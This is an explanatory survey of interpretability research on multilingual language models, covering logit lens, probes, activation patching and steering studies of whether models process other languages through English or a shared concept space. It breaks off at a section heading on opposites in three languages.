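# Shared and language-specific processing in multilingual language models, and why expressed values change with the prompt language

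## What does it mean for a model to share processing across languages?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes many languages. Its developers train the whole network to predict text from an enormous mixed collection, usually with far more English than any other language, rather than building a separate part for each language. The same learned numbers are therefore used for every language. Researchers want to know how much of the network's processing is shared by all its languages and how much is specific to one. The question matters for values as well as grammar, because a model's answers to moral, political and cultural questions can change with the prompt language, meaning the language the user writes in.

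*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) gives the example of a story about a young man who has been dating a recovering addict for six months. She is pregnant, and his wealthy parents will not help her with money until she takes a paternity test. A language model condemned the parents' ultimatum when given the story in English, but backed the parents when given a standard Chinese translation.

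According to the late-output hypothesis, the network reaches the same judgement of the parents whichever language the story is in, and the difference arises only as it puts that judgement into English or Chinese words. Alternatively, the processing of the two versions may diverge much earlier, so that the network has already formed two judgements before it puts anything into words. Li and colleagues make some progress on this question without looking inside the model, by varying the language of the story separately from the language in which the model writes out its reasoning, but they say their work does not show the internal computation. Going further means examining that computation directly, which requires knowing the network's parts.

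### One sentence through a transformer

Most of today's large language models are transformers, which turn text into lists of numbers and then revise those lists many times. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) uses the example prompt "The capital of Canada is", which the model should continue with "Ottawa".

The model's tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama-2, a family of Meta models with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. This vocabulary suits English better than other languages. Of the simple words used in the study's tests, 55% of the French ones had their own token, compared with only 13% of the Russian ones.

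Each token then gets a vector, a list of numbers from a lookup table (8,192 numbers in the largest Llama-2). The vector passes through a stack of layers, 80 in that model, and each layer adds an adjustment to it:

state after layer j = state after layer j − 1 + f(states of this token and all earlier tokens after layer j − 1)

The layer learns the function f during training. Because f also takes in the earlier tokens, the vector above "is", which at first represents only "is", can gain information about "capital" and "Canada" as it passes through the layers. A hidden state is the vector for one token position after a given layer. The terms early, middle and late loosely describe layers near the input, in between, and near the output. Which layers these are depends on the model. Layer 16 is the last one in the small Llama 3.2 1B and an early one in the largest Llama-2.

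After the final layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at "is" by the output matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the model answers correctly, "Ottawa" has the highest probability.

No part of this procedure is designed for a particular language. The Dutch version, "De hoofdstad van Canada is", goes through the same layers and the same output matrix. Any division of labour between languages comes from training, and researchers have to look for it in the hidden states.

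### Three possibilities

Schut and colleagues distinguish three hypotheses about a multilingual model's main processing. One is that it centres on English, or on whichever language dominated the training data. If so, the middle-layer states for the Dutch sentence should already favour English words, and an intervention built from English text should change Dutch output at least as well as one built from Dutch text.

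Alternatively, the middle layers might not work in any particular language. Then "the capital of Canada" and "hoofdstad van Canada" should have much the same middle-layer state. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) measures this by finding the average position of all Spanish sentences, of all Portuguese sentences and of all French sentences, then comparing translations of a single sentence with those averages. In a language-neutral layer, the Spanish version should be no closer to the Spanish average than the Portuguese version is. Interventions should also work about equally well whatever language they come from.

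Or each language might have its own processing from start to finish. Middle-layer states should then group by language first and by meaning second. The model could be able to supply a fact in English but not in Dutch, and a hidden state from a Dutch run should be of little use when inserted in the middle of an English one.

The dispute is mostly over positions between the view that models process text in English and the view that they process it in no particular language. Wendler and colleagues saw English words appear in the middle layers of Llama-2. They propose that middle-layer states represent concepts, and that these concepts lie nearer to English words than to Chinese ones because almost 90% of the training text was English. On this view, English is a pivot "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense". They do not conclude that the model translates everything into English first.

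A model could also do different things at different depths. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a picture that several groups have proposed, in which early layers map the input language into a shared concept space, middle layers process concepts, and late layers map the result to the output language. This picture fits the late-output hypothesis best but does not imply it, because a network could have the same internal state for "flower" in every language and still reach different verdicts on the parents in different languages.

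### Looking inside

The cheapest way to look is the logit lens. Take a hidden state h from the middle of the stack, pretend it is the final one, and apply the output matrix W to it:

softmax(W h)

The result is the probability each word in the vocabulary would have if the network stopped there. (Researchers usually apply the model's final rescaling step to h first.) Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 a short list of French words with their Chinese translations and left the translation of the last word, "fleur", for the model to complete. The final layer favoured the correct 花, while intermediate layers favoured the English word "flower".

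The lens can only return vocabulary items, so a state that represented flowers in general would still appear as a word in some language, presumably the nearest one. Finding "flower" in the middle layers is therefore consistent both with a model that works in English and with one whose concepts are only closer to English than to other languages. The lens also misses any part of the state that doesn't line up with the word vectors in the output matrix, even if later layers depend heavily on it.

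A simpler problem is that ordinary training does not fit middle-layer states to the output matrix. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models, including the multilingual BLOOM. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because the correction learns to reproduce the model's final prediction, so it would turn a middle-layer "flower" into 花 and hide the English word they were looking for.

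A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states to predict a property such as the language of the text. If it succeeds on new sentences, the hidden states contain that information. If it fails, the information may be absent, or the classifier may be too simple to detect it. Martins and Dunn trained probes for over 200 languages on every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. The probes could identify the language at every layer, including the middle layers, where earlier work had led the researchers to expect less information about language.

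Activation patching changes the model's computation by copying a hidden state from a run on one prompt into a run on another, at the same depth. Researchers then check how the output changes. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses one prompt that asks for the Italian translation of a German word, and another that asks for the Chinese translation of a French word with a different meaning. The last token's hidden state is copied from the first run into the second. If the second run then produces the German word's meaning in Chinese, the state carried a concept that the run could use without the first run's output language. If it produces Italian, the state also carried the language. Repeating the swap at every layer shows where the outcome changes. Because patching replaces the whole vector, it doesn't show which part of the vector mattered.

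A gentler intervention is to add a steering vector, which is a direction, to the hidden state while the model runs. Schut and colleagues describe subtracting the state for "hate" from the state for "love", multiplying the difference by a chosen strength, and adding the result to the hidden state so that the output shifts towards love. Researchers can test the language-neutral hypothesis directly by computing the same direction from Dutch, French or Chinese text and comparing the effects. If the strength is too high, the states leave their normal range and the model starts to repeat itself or write nonsense. Even successful steering shows only that the direction can change the output, not whether the model relies on that direction without the intervention.

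Finally, a sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. A feature may correspond to something a person can name, though the name is the researcher's interpretation. Researchers can then check whether the same feature is active for the French and Chinese versions of a sentence. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that representations can be geometrically similar across languages without being interchangeable.

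The logit lens, the probe and the sparse autoencoder used alone find information in a model's state, while patching and steering test whether changing the state changes what the model does. This distinction matters throughout the subject. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) notes that a high logit lens score shows that the state lines up with some output but "does not by itself establish" that later computation uses it.

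The presence of language-specific information is easy to mistake for its use. Martins and Dunn find that sentence representations in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B still cluster by language, and take this as initial evidence that the model uses language-specific information there. But the clustering shows only that the information is present. Each layer works only from the previous layer's output, so a model that has to continue in Portuguese must carry "Portuguese" through the layers somehow, even if all its reasoning is language-neutral.

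Suppose, in the example of the parents and the paternity test, that a probe recovered "the parents are in the wrong" from the middle layers for both the English and the Chinese story. This alone would not show that the judgement is shared and that the last few layers cause the split verdict, because the probe might have detected something else that doesn't affect the verdict, such as the tone in which the story describes the parents. To find out, one would have to shift the model's internal state along the direction the probe found and check whether the verdict changes in both languages by a similar amount.

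### The surprise of multilingual BERT

Early evidence that one network might share its processing between languages came from multilingual BERT, a 12-layer transformer that Google released in 2018. It was trained to fill in missing words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages, with no marker for which language it was reading and no mechanism to make it represent translations similarly. Yet Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, found that after further training on a task in one language, the model could do the same task in another. After training to label parts of speech only in Urdu, it labelled them in Hindi with 91% accuracy, although the two languages use different scripts. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found similarly strong transfer across five tasks and 39 languages.

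Transfer was much less accurate from English to Japanese (49%) than from English to Bulgarian (87%). Pires and colleagues suspected that word order caused the difference, since English shares its word order with Bulgarian but not with Japanese.

They also tried a geometric test. For 5,000 pairs of translated sentences, they computed the average step from an English hidden state to its German counterpart. They then added that step to each English hidden state and checked whether the nearest German sentence was the right translation. In all but the lowest layers, it was right more than half the time. The languages therefore occupied separate regions with much the same internal layout, so clusters of the kind Martins and Dunn report do not rule out a shared space.

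Pires and colleagues guessed that this sharing arises without explicit training because strings common to many languages, such as numbers and web addresses, pull the representations of other words together. *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models* (Wu, Conneau and colleagues, 2019) tested this guess by training small two-language models with no shared vocabulary. Transfer between languages hardly suffered, with accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another falling by about one point. Giving each language its own word vectors and its own copy of the bottom six of eight layers lowered accuracy by nearly 30 points and reduced transfer to chance. Shared parameters therefore mattered far more than shared words. The team also trained separate models on one language each and found that a simple rotation could largely align their internal representations. They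 hypothesize that different languages lead to similarly shaped representations anyway, and that a network with limited capacity saves room by overlapping them.

Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *First Align, then Predict*, wanted to know which layers did this. They distrusted probes for the reason above, so they reset chosen layers of multilingual BERT to random numbers before training it on a task. With the bottom two layers reset, a model that learned grammatical parsing from English lost about one point on English and almost 16 on other languages. With the top two reset, it lost almost nothing on English and gained a point on other languages. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and the upper layers solve the task regardless of language. The experiment is coarse, but because it is an intervention, it gives some evidence about what the model uses.

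That conclusion does not automatically apply to a model that generates text. The tasks ended in labels such as "noun", which are the same for every language, so the upper layers never had to produce words in Hindi or Japanese. When Pires and colleagues tested multilingual BERT without this extra training, matching sentences to their translations became less accurate in the last few layers. They thought this might be because filling in a missing word requires information about the particular language. A chatbot always needs that information, because it has to give its verdict on the parents in English or in Chinese. At some layer, the network has to select the words of one language.

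## Do multilingual models work in English internally?

A popular claim is that multilingual language models think in English and translate the answer at the end. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news article that makes this claim about Estonian, and they tested it on Llama-2. English made up 89.7% of that model's two trillion training tokens, German 0.17% and Chinese 0.13%. The Chinese share still comes to 2.6 billion tokens, which is enough for the model to handle simple Chinese. With so much English in its training data, Llama-2 should be among the capable multilingual models most likely to process other languages through English.

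### From "fleur" to "花" in 80 layers

It is hard to say which language a hidden state is "in", because many tokens belong to several languages. For example, "an" is a word in both English and German. The team therefore wrote prompts with only one sensible next word and chose words whose language is unmistakable. Chinese worked best, with 139 words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have English translations that are too. For French, German and Russian, the team excluded every word that starts with the same token as its English translation.

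The model had three tasks, one of which was the translation task with "fleur". In the repetition task, it was given four Chinese words, each written twice, and had to copy a fifth. In the cloze task, it had to fill the gap in a short definition, such as the Chinese version of "A '___' is used to play sports like soccer and basketball".

At every layer, the team applied the logit lens to the last token's hidden state and noted the probability of the Chinese answer (花) and of its English counterpart ("flower"). They also computed the entropy of the whole distribution, which measures in bits how widely the probability spreads over the vocabulary. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, the entropy would be about 15 bits. If one were certain, it would be zero. Averaged over the prompts that ask for a Chinese translation, the largest Llama-2 went through three phases:

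| Layers | Entropy | Leading answer, in the case of "fleur" |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | "flower" |
| 71–80 | low | 花 |

In the first half of the model, the entropy is about 14 bits, as high as if sixteen thousand tokens were equally likely, so the lens yields almost no information about the next word. Wendler and colleagues think these layers are still joining tokens into words and words into larger units. Around the middle, the entropy drops to the equivalent of two to four equally likely tokens, and the English answer is the most likely. The Chinese answer gains probability slowly and overtakes the English one only near the end. The two smaller Llama-2 models showed the same pattern, as did Mistral-7B, a model from a different company.

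In the repetition task, the English word still came up first in most languages, even though copying a word requires no translation and hardly any understanding. The team suggests that the model must first recognise that the task is to copy, and that it does so with representations close to English. Chinese was the exception, since the Chinese word rose together with the English one. They attribute this to the tokenizer, because every Chinese word in the test had its own token and most Russian words did not. Their Estonian results make this explanation doubtful. Only one of the 99 Estonian words had its own token, but when the smallest Llama-2 model copied Estonian, the Estonian word also overtook the English one in the middle layers.

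### Why "flower" in the middle need not be a translation

If Llama-2 literally translated "fleur" into English before doing anything else, its middle-layer state should closely resemble its state when it is about to output "flower". The logit lens can't test this because softmax only compares tokens with each other, so a state that mostly encodes other things but slightly favors "flower" over other tokens also decodes to "flower".

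The lens can give "flower" a probability close to 1 even when the hidden state points mostly in other directions. In the largest Llama-2, hidden states have a length of about 90 and the token vectors in the output matrix have a length of about 1.5, so a token's score is roughly 137 times the cosine of the angle between the two. If one token's cosine is 0.05 higher than another's, its score is about 7 points higher, and softmax makes it roughly a thousand times as likely.

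Wendler and colleagues therefore measured how much of a state the output matrix can pick up at all. They call this quantity token energy:

E(h)² = (average of cos²(h, u) over all token vectors u) ÷ (average of cos²(u, u′) over all pairs of token vectors u and u′)

The top line measures how closely the hidden state h lines up with the vocabulary as a whole. The bottom line measures how closely the token vectors line up with each other, so a state that points the way a typical token vector does has an energy of about 1. A state at right angles to every token vector has an energy of 0. In matrix form, where v is the number of tokens and Û is the output matrix after scaling each row to length one, this becomes:

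E(h)² = (‖Ûh‖² / (v‖h‖²)) ÷ (‖ÛÛᵀ‖² / v²)

(The last norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.)

Token energy stayed at around 20% until about layer 70, then rose to 30% just as the Chinese word replaced "flower". So the whole time the lens gives "flower", most of the state points in directions that have no effect on the lens. The team therefore describes the model's common language as "concepts that are biased toward English" and not as English. They think the rest of the state holds information such as the context and the language the answer has to be in. The last ten layers discard what the next word doesn't need and turn the state towards 花.

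This reading is reasonable, but the measurement supports it less firmly than the neat phases suggest. When the model has settled on 花, the energy is still only 30%, 10 points higher than in the phase interpreted as "holding a concept". Low energy rules out a state that contains only "flower", but the state could still contain "flower" plus a good deal of information about the context and the need to answer in Chinese. The team also mapped the states in two dimensions and found that they passed through a cluster of English words before reaching a cluster of Chinese ones. If only the concept of a flower lay close to "flower", it isn't obvious why the states would come close to other English words as well.

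### Whole sentences instead of single words

Schut and colleagues studied text closer to ordinary writing than prompts with one correct next word. They had four models write freely in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked for English words in the intermediate layers. In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly on a lake. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave English words where the model went on to write "eau" (water), "lac" (lake) and "soleil" (sun), but not where it wrote "du" (of the) or "le" (the).

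To count such cases, they had each model generate 720 sentences. For every word, they gave GPT-4o the English words that the lens had produced across the layers and asked it to grade the best match from 1 to 5. They counted a grade of 4 or 5 as routing through English. For Mandarin, where no word shares its spelling with an English one, the shares were:

| Model | Languages its developers trained it for | Mandarin words routed through English |
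|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 71% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 41% |

The order is consistent with English routing falling as training becomes more multilingual. Schut and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain the order, because Mixtral also routes more French and German through English than Llama does, although both models were trained on plenty of both languages. They suggest that model size may matter too. Four models are too few to separate the effect of size from that of multilingual training.

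The percentages are best for comparing models with each other. A word counts if a close English synonym appears at any layer, and the grading is generous. In one of the examples given to GPT-4o, "how" counts as a match for the Dutch "waarop", which means "on which". The team also looked only for English, so the percentages don't measure how often a German word would have appeared in the layers before a Dutch one.

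Nouns and verbs went through English far more often than other words. In Llama and Aya, prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom did. Schut and colleagues conclude that the models use a space close to English to choose the words that carry meaning, and handle grammatical words in the language of the text. Alternatively, grammatical words may be harder to match. French "du" corresponds to two English words, "of the", and often to none, so the lens might have no suitable English word to give.

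Their second experiment changes the computation, so it doesn't depend on the lens. For each of 72 target words, such as "animal", they built five steering vectors, each from sentences about that topic in a different language. They then added one of these vectors while the model completed an open-ended prompt, along with another vector that pushed the output towards the desired language. They counted steering as successful if the target word appeared in the output and the text didn't stutter. Vectors from English text worked best overall, even better than vectors from the language the model was writing in, which counts against the language-neutral hypothesis.

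However, I would expect some English advantage even in a neutral space, because a model that knows English best may estimate a topic most cleanly from English text. Llama's tokenizer also splits the English target words into fewer tokens than the German ones, 1.4 on average compared with 2.1. The vectors for the same topic were very similar across languages, with a cosine of around 0.8. The steering results therefore favour a space that leans towards English over a perfectly neutral one, but they don't show that the concepts themselves are English.

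The last experiment used facts about capital cities. Suppose the state for "the capital of Canada" is a sum of one part for Ottawa and one for English, and the state for "hoofdstad van Canada" is the same Ottawa part plus one for Dutch. A blend of the two states should then still contain Ottawa in full:

α · h(hoofdstad van Canada) + (1 − α) · h(capital of Canada) = h(Ottawa) + α · h(Dutch) + (1 − α) · h(English)

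Schut and colleagues fed such blends back into the models. The models' accuracy generally stayed between their accuracies in the two languages, and the main change was in the language of the answer. This fits the idea that the two languages share a representation of the fact. All four models also tended to answer more often in English than in the blend's other language.

Schut and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Wendler and colleagues, whom they read as claiming that the concept space is universal, but the disagreement is narrower than that. If concepts lie nearer to English words, as Wendler and colleagues hold, directions taken from English text should match them best. Schut and colleagues suggest the findings could be reconciled if a model encodes a concept in several ways and uses only some of them when it writes. Tasks with one correct word might then bring out different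 encodings from tasks with many possible continuations.

### Models with a second main language

If the lean towards English comes from the training text, models trained on a different mix of languages should lean differently. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared three models of the same size and depth: Llama-2; Swallow, which is Llama-2 trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese; and LLM-jp, which was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese. The team used much the same three tasks as Wendler and colleagues, with two-character words, and calculated each word's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

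When the answer had to be in Japanese, Llama-2's middle layers again showed English. Swallow's showed a mixture of English and Japanese, and LLM-jp's showed mostly Japanese, with almost no English in the repetition and cloze tasks. This is good evidence that the middle layers favour the languages that dominated training, and that English has no special role in the architecture.

The team then asked for answers in French and Chinese, which neither Japanese model had seen much of. LLM-jp's middle layers favoured English when the target language was French and Japanese when it was Chinese, which suggests that a model with two main languages relies more on the one closer to the target. Swallow fits this pattern less well. English stayed stronger than Japanese throughout, and in translation between French and Chinese, Japanese was stronger when the target was French than when it was Chinese. The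 team suspects stray French–Chinese word pairs in the training data but couldn't check.

Part of the link between Chinese and Japanese may come from their shared characters. The team chose word pairs that differ between the two languages, but in their example, "principle", the Japanese 原則 and the Chinese 原则 have the same first character. A state that makes the Chinese word more likely would therefore also make the Japanese one more likely.

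They also asked the models, in Japanese, in which month the Japanese school term starts. The answer is April, or "four". In Llama-2's middle layers the favoured answer was "nine", for September, when American schools usually start, and "four" appeared only in later layers. In Swallow, "nine" came up once, at layer 36, and in LLM-jp it didn't come up at all. Llama-2's late layers therefore changed the content of the favoured answer as well as its language. One question can't show whether an English lean brings anglophone values with it, but this result is a reason not to assume that late layers only find words for a finished answer.

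Another test on Swallow suggests the opposite. For 30 pairs of English and Japanese words, Zhong and colleagues averaged the change in the hidden state between layer 26, where the top words were English, and the final layer. Adding this average vector to the states at layer 26 was enough to change the top words from English to Japanese. For simple vocabulary, at least, the last third of the model seems to make nearly the same adjustment for every word.

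In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) applied the logit lens to the 8-billion-parameter version of Aya-23, which Cohere trained on a relatively balanced mix of 23 languages. They compared it with Llama 3.1 and a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese, on 54 translation tasks across 13 languages. When Llama 3.1 translated from English into Chinese, English was dominant until the final layers. In the Chinese-adapted model, Chinese was dominant almost throughout. In Aya-23, several languages were active at once between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target.

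English was still the strongest of these languages. The source words in this example were English, which would raise its score anyway, and the authors admit that some overlap between Chinese and Japanese words probably remains. Across all the tasks, however, Aya-23's pattern differed significantly from Llama 3.1's for 8 of the 13 languages. In all three models, the output language affected the middle layers more than the input language did. Balanced training data seems to weaken the lean towards English without removing it.

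Newer models that write out long chains of reasoning may also rely on English internally. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the models' internal predictions develop very similarly across languages and broadly match the English pattern, which they take to suggest an English-centred route.

### Three probes, three answers

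Nearly all the evidence above, apart from the steering and blended-state results, comes from the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared three probes on up to 12 models and 27 languages to test whether other methods would assign the same latent language to the same hidden states. The results differed systematically between probes.

Each probe takes a hidden state and returns a probability for every candidate language. With the logit lens, the team let a middle layer produce a few words of text and had a language-identification program label them. With the tuned lens, they did the same after applying the correction learned for that layer. The clustering probe ignores the output matrix altogether. For each layer, it takes hidden states from up to 100 prompts per language and describes each language as a cloud of points with a centre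 and a spread. It then calculates how likely a new state is to belong to each cloud. (Its technical name is a Gaussian mixture model.)

The main comparison used exam-style questions in ten languages, none of them English. In the later layers, the logit lens assigned a large share of probability to English. The tuned lens moved most of that share to the language of the question, and the clustering probe also gave English much less. The contrast was sharpest for models such as Llama 3.1, between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network. For a Turkish question, the logit lens could label a state as English when the clustering probe labeled the same state as Turkish.

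The logit lens can only output tokens from the model's vocabulary, so it is biased towards English in an English-heavy model. As measured by token energy, it also misses most of the hidden state, and its output in this test was hard to interpret for some models.

The tuned lens leans the other way because of how it learns. For each layer j, it replaces the logit lens formula with

softmax(W(Aⱼh + bⱼ))

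and training adjusts the matrix Aⱼ and the vector bⱼ until the result matches the model's final layer. A Turkish text nearly always ends in a Turkish prediction. If the middle-layer state looks English, training treats this as an error and corrects it. This was Wendler and colleagues' reason for not using it, and the shift that Bayazit and colleagues observed is what they feared.

The tuned lens result is still informative because the correction at a given layer is the same for every input, and the team fitted it on a balanced mixture of languages. It can turn an English-looking state into Turkish for a Turkish question, and into Finnish for a Finnish one, only if the state already contains some information about which language comes next. So a state can be closest to English words and also contain what the model needs to continue in Turkish, and the two lenses pick up different parts of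 it.

The researchers train the clustering probe on states labelled with the language of the input text. The probe can use any lasting trace of that language, possibly including its script or how the tokenizer splits it, so it tends to favour the language of the question. Token position also matters. In this test, Bayazit and colleagues read the states around the midpoint of the question, where information about Turkish is still useful for processing a Turkish sentence. Wendler and colleagues read the last token, where the model is about to answer.

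However, the clustering probe does not identify the input language in every layer. In Llama-2 and Aya-23, its confidence drops in the early layers and recovers later. In Apertus, an open model built for many languages, its confidence stays low until late in the network. The languages' clusters apparently overlap in the layers before that, as one would expect if the languages share a space. In OLMo-2, whose training centred on English, the languages stay apart in nearly every layer. English-heavy training therefore doesn't always produce the same internal arrangement.

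The team also checked saved versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus from 210 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens, and agreement between the logit lens and the clustering probe stayed low throughout. They had expected the extra training that turns a model into a chat assistant to push it towards English, since the data used for it is often less multilingual, but it made little difference.

Bayazit and colleagues did not find agreement between probes, which would have supported the idea of a single internal language. They can't say which probe is right, because nobody can observe a latent language directly. The models in their main comparisons all have 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the team ran no interventions. They therefore object only to what people infer from the probes.

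### Which claims survive

The basic observation of Wendler and colleagues still holds. In models with English-heavy training, the logit lens gives the English word before the word in the target language, and Bayazit and colleagues saw this again in Llama-2 even when neither the source nor the target was English. This observation describes where the states lie relative to the output vectors, and no result from another probe contradicts it. Comparisons between models also hold as long as the probe stays the same. In the translation task, the competing English signal was strong in Llama-2, weaker in Aya-23 and weaker still in Apertus. The steering result holds too, because it didn't depend on inferring a language from a state, but a simpler explanation for it remains possible, that English vectors are cleaner.

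The evidence does not support the claim that a model has one internal language that a probe can identify. Nor does it justify reading the 41% for Aya-23 as the share of the model's thinking that happens in English. The literal version of the claim, in which the model translates the prompt into English, solves the problem and translates the answer back, has the least support. Token energy is moderate evidence against it. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* also reports that models sometimes do better on a task in another language than in English, which would be surprising if they always solved problems in English.

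The lens picks up English-leaning states, but testing whether later layers use them requires interventions such as activation patching.

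## Do languages share a concept space that drives the output?

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Clément Dumas, Chris Wendler and colleagues used activation patching to change the concept and the output language separately in Llama-2, testing whether its middle layers hold concepts that belong to no particular language. Suppose the model is translating the French word "citron" (lemon) into Chinese. If its concept of a lemon is independent of language, replacing that concept with another should still produce Chinese, and changing the output language to Italian should still produce the word for lemon.

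### Swapping the language, then the concept

The team worked mainly with the smallest Llama-2, whose 32 layers they number from 0 to 31. The target prompt asks for the Chinese for "citron", and the source prompt asks for the Italian for the German word for "book". When the team copied the last token's hidden state from the source run into the target run at one layer, there were four possible answers:

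| Answer after the patch | What the copied state contributed |
|---|---|
| 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | nothing that changed the answer |
| "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | its output language, but not its concept |
| 书 (book, in Chinese) | its concept, but not its output language |
| "libro" (book, in Italian) | both |

A patch replaces only one vector, so later layers can still use every other token of the target prompt. If the copied state does not yet contain a concept, those layers can get the concept "lemon" from the token "citron". The layer at which the answer changes therefore shows when a piece of information reaches the last token.

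Across 200 pairs of prompts, patches at layers 0 to 11 left the answer as 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon"). Patches from layer 12 to about layer 16 changed only the language, giving the Italian "limone", and later patches also changed the concept, giving "libro" ("book"). Llama-2 therefore sets the output language at the last token a few layers before it represents the concept there. This order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues note that Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order when models recalled facts.

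The model never answered 书 ("book") because the prompt's last token already holds the output language by the time it holds the concept. To swap the concept alone, the team patched an earlier position, the last token of the word to be translated. They replaced the state at "citron" with the state at the German word for "book", at a chosen layer and all later layers. Replacing a single layer would not have been enough, since the prompt's last token seems to collect the concept over several layers. When the replacement began by layer 15, the model answered 书 with high probability. When it began later, the prompt's last token had already picked up the concept of lemon.

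### What an average over languages can show

These two swaps alone don't prove that the model represents the concept independently of language. The model might store "German book" as a single, inseparable representation and have a separate routine for each pair of languages. Inserting the German state into the Chinese prompt would then trigger the German-to-Chinese routine, and the model would still output 书.

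Averaging the state at a word across several languages can distinguish between the two explanations. If the state is a sum of a concept and a language, as in Schut and colleagues' blends of facts about capital cities, the average keeps the concept and blurs only the language. But if the concept and language are inseparable, the average mixes different things, and the model should process it poorly.

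The team averaged the states from five prompts, each asking for a translation of the same concept from a different language (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish or Russian). Inserting this average into the French-to-Chinese prompt made the right Chinese word more probable than inserting the state from a single language did. Averaging over several prompts with the same language pair did not produce this gain. The team compares the effect to a majority vote, which keeps the concept the languages share and cancels out their differences. Six other models, from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 2 70B, gave the same result.

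An averaged state could also guide a longer text. The team gave Llama-2 a prompt that lists words with their definitions, replaced the state at the final word with an average for another concept, and let the model write the definition. A separate program compared the meaning of these definitions with that of reference definitions. They were about as close to the references as the definitions the model wrote when the prompt contained the word for that concept, or slightly closer.

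In the translation test, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from a prompt that contained the Chinese word for the concept. The French version of the definition test avoids this weakness because French was not among the languages in the average.

Averaging can also hide small differences between languages. If the German and Spanish concepts of a book were slightly different, their average would still be close to both, and 书 would still be the nearest Chinese word. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large differences between languages' concepts, but weak evidence against small ones. Small differences hardly matter for lemons and books. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only very simple concepts, and none like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected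 to nature. They also suggest that Western cultural biases may spread through the shared concept space, but they did not test this.

### When the shared space appears, and what patching improves

A model could start with separate concepts for each language and merge them gradually. Felicia Körner and colleagues tested this in *When Meanings Meet* by repeating the averaging experiment on 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during training. EuroLLM is a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens, mostly in European languages. For the first 90% of training, English made up half of the text, French and Spanish about 6% each, and Finnish and Estonian about 1% each.

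In one example, the team inserts an averaged state for "mill" while the model is translating the Estonian word "seelik" (skirt) into French. If the patch works, the model writes "moulin". In the main condition, the average excluded English and both languages of the target prompt, so the answer could not leak as it might have with Llama-2. The team also required the model to get the whole word right, because "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. They used 398 nouns, many more than the earlier work.

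The baseline was ordinary translation, in which the model is given the word for "mill" with no intervention. For most language pairs, patching did as well as this baseline or better at nearly every stage of training, so an average over languages could drive the output early in training.

To check whether language-specific concepts formed before shared ones, the team also inserted states from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. English dominated the training text, so if the model built its English concepts first and shared them later, these states should have worked far better than the multilingual average in the early versions. For answers in English, they did work best at first, but the average worked nearly as well. For answers in Chinese or Russian, they worked no better than the average and sometimes worse. Körner and colleagues conclude that language-specific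 concept spaces do not form much earlier than shared ones.

The improvement from patching over ordinary translation depended more on the output language than on the input language. It was largest for English, smaller for Chinese and smallest for Russian, which had the smallest share of the training text of the three. This pattern would be expected if the patch supplies the shared concept but the model still has to find the word, which can be harder in Russian.

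Native speakers then reviewed the answers and found that some of the improvement came from clarifying ambiguous words rather than from better translation. For example, the French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model chose "avocado" without the patch and "attorney", the answer the test expected, with it. Most of the other languages in the average have separate words for the two meanings, so they reinforce only the intended one.

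Similarly, the unpatched model copied the French word "tour" unchanged into English, and the averaged state made it write the expected "tower". EuroLLM learns to copy very early in training, and at first it tends to copy even when the prompt asks for a translation. The translation of the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow", both of which are correct.

These cases show that combining several languages can remove ambiguity as well as noise. Ordinary translation from one word never gets that help, so the higher score that Dumas and colleagues found should not be taken as a measure of how well the model translates. The explanation still presupposes a good deal of sharing, because the other languages could override "avocado" only if the model can use their combined states.

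Most wrong answers were related to the right one, such as "dress" for "skirt" or "drink" for "liquor". The share of completely wrong answers stayed about the same or fell during training, so the averaged states seem to carry part of the meaning before the model can produce the exact word from them. But with French or Spanish as the input language, patching produced more wrong answers for the rarest nouns than ordinary translation did.

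### Opposites in three languages

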